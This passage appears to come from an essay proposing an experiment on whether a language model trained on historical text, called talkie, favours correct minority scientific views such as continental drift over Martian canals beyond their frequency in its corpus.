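In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that continents move, which most geologists did not accept until the 1960s. In the same period the astronomer Percival Lowell argued that Martians had dug canals, and most astronomers rightly disagreed. Suppose each view appears in 10 per cent of a corpus's passages on its subject. A model that follows frequency should give each view a probability of about 10 per cent. A model that draws on connected facts, such as matching fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic, should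 give moving continents a higher probability than Martian canals. The probabilities in a single pair could differ by chance, so the test would need dozens of pairs.

The necessary models, talkie's base model and its web-trained twin, are already public and listed on talkie-lm's release page, *talkie 13b*. The questions can be tested on the twin, which should accept that continents move and reject canals on Mars. Each prompt should use the language of the period and state a date, so that talkie does not average over a century of opinion. Luo and colleagues found that rewriting everyday questions in old-fashioned prose raised TypewriterLM's score from 36 to 40 per cent and lowered a modern Qwen model's from 66 to 54 per cent.

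The researchers would also have to vary the reputation of each view's supporters. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, campaigned against smallpox vaccination. If a model favoured minority views whose supporters were right about much else, including Wallace's opposition to vaccination, this would support the idea of a hidden variable for reliable writers. If it favoured the correct views even when their supporters were obscure, and leaks could not explain this, it would have learned something about the world that most writers of its era had missed.
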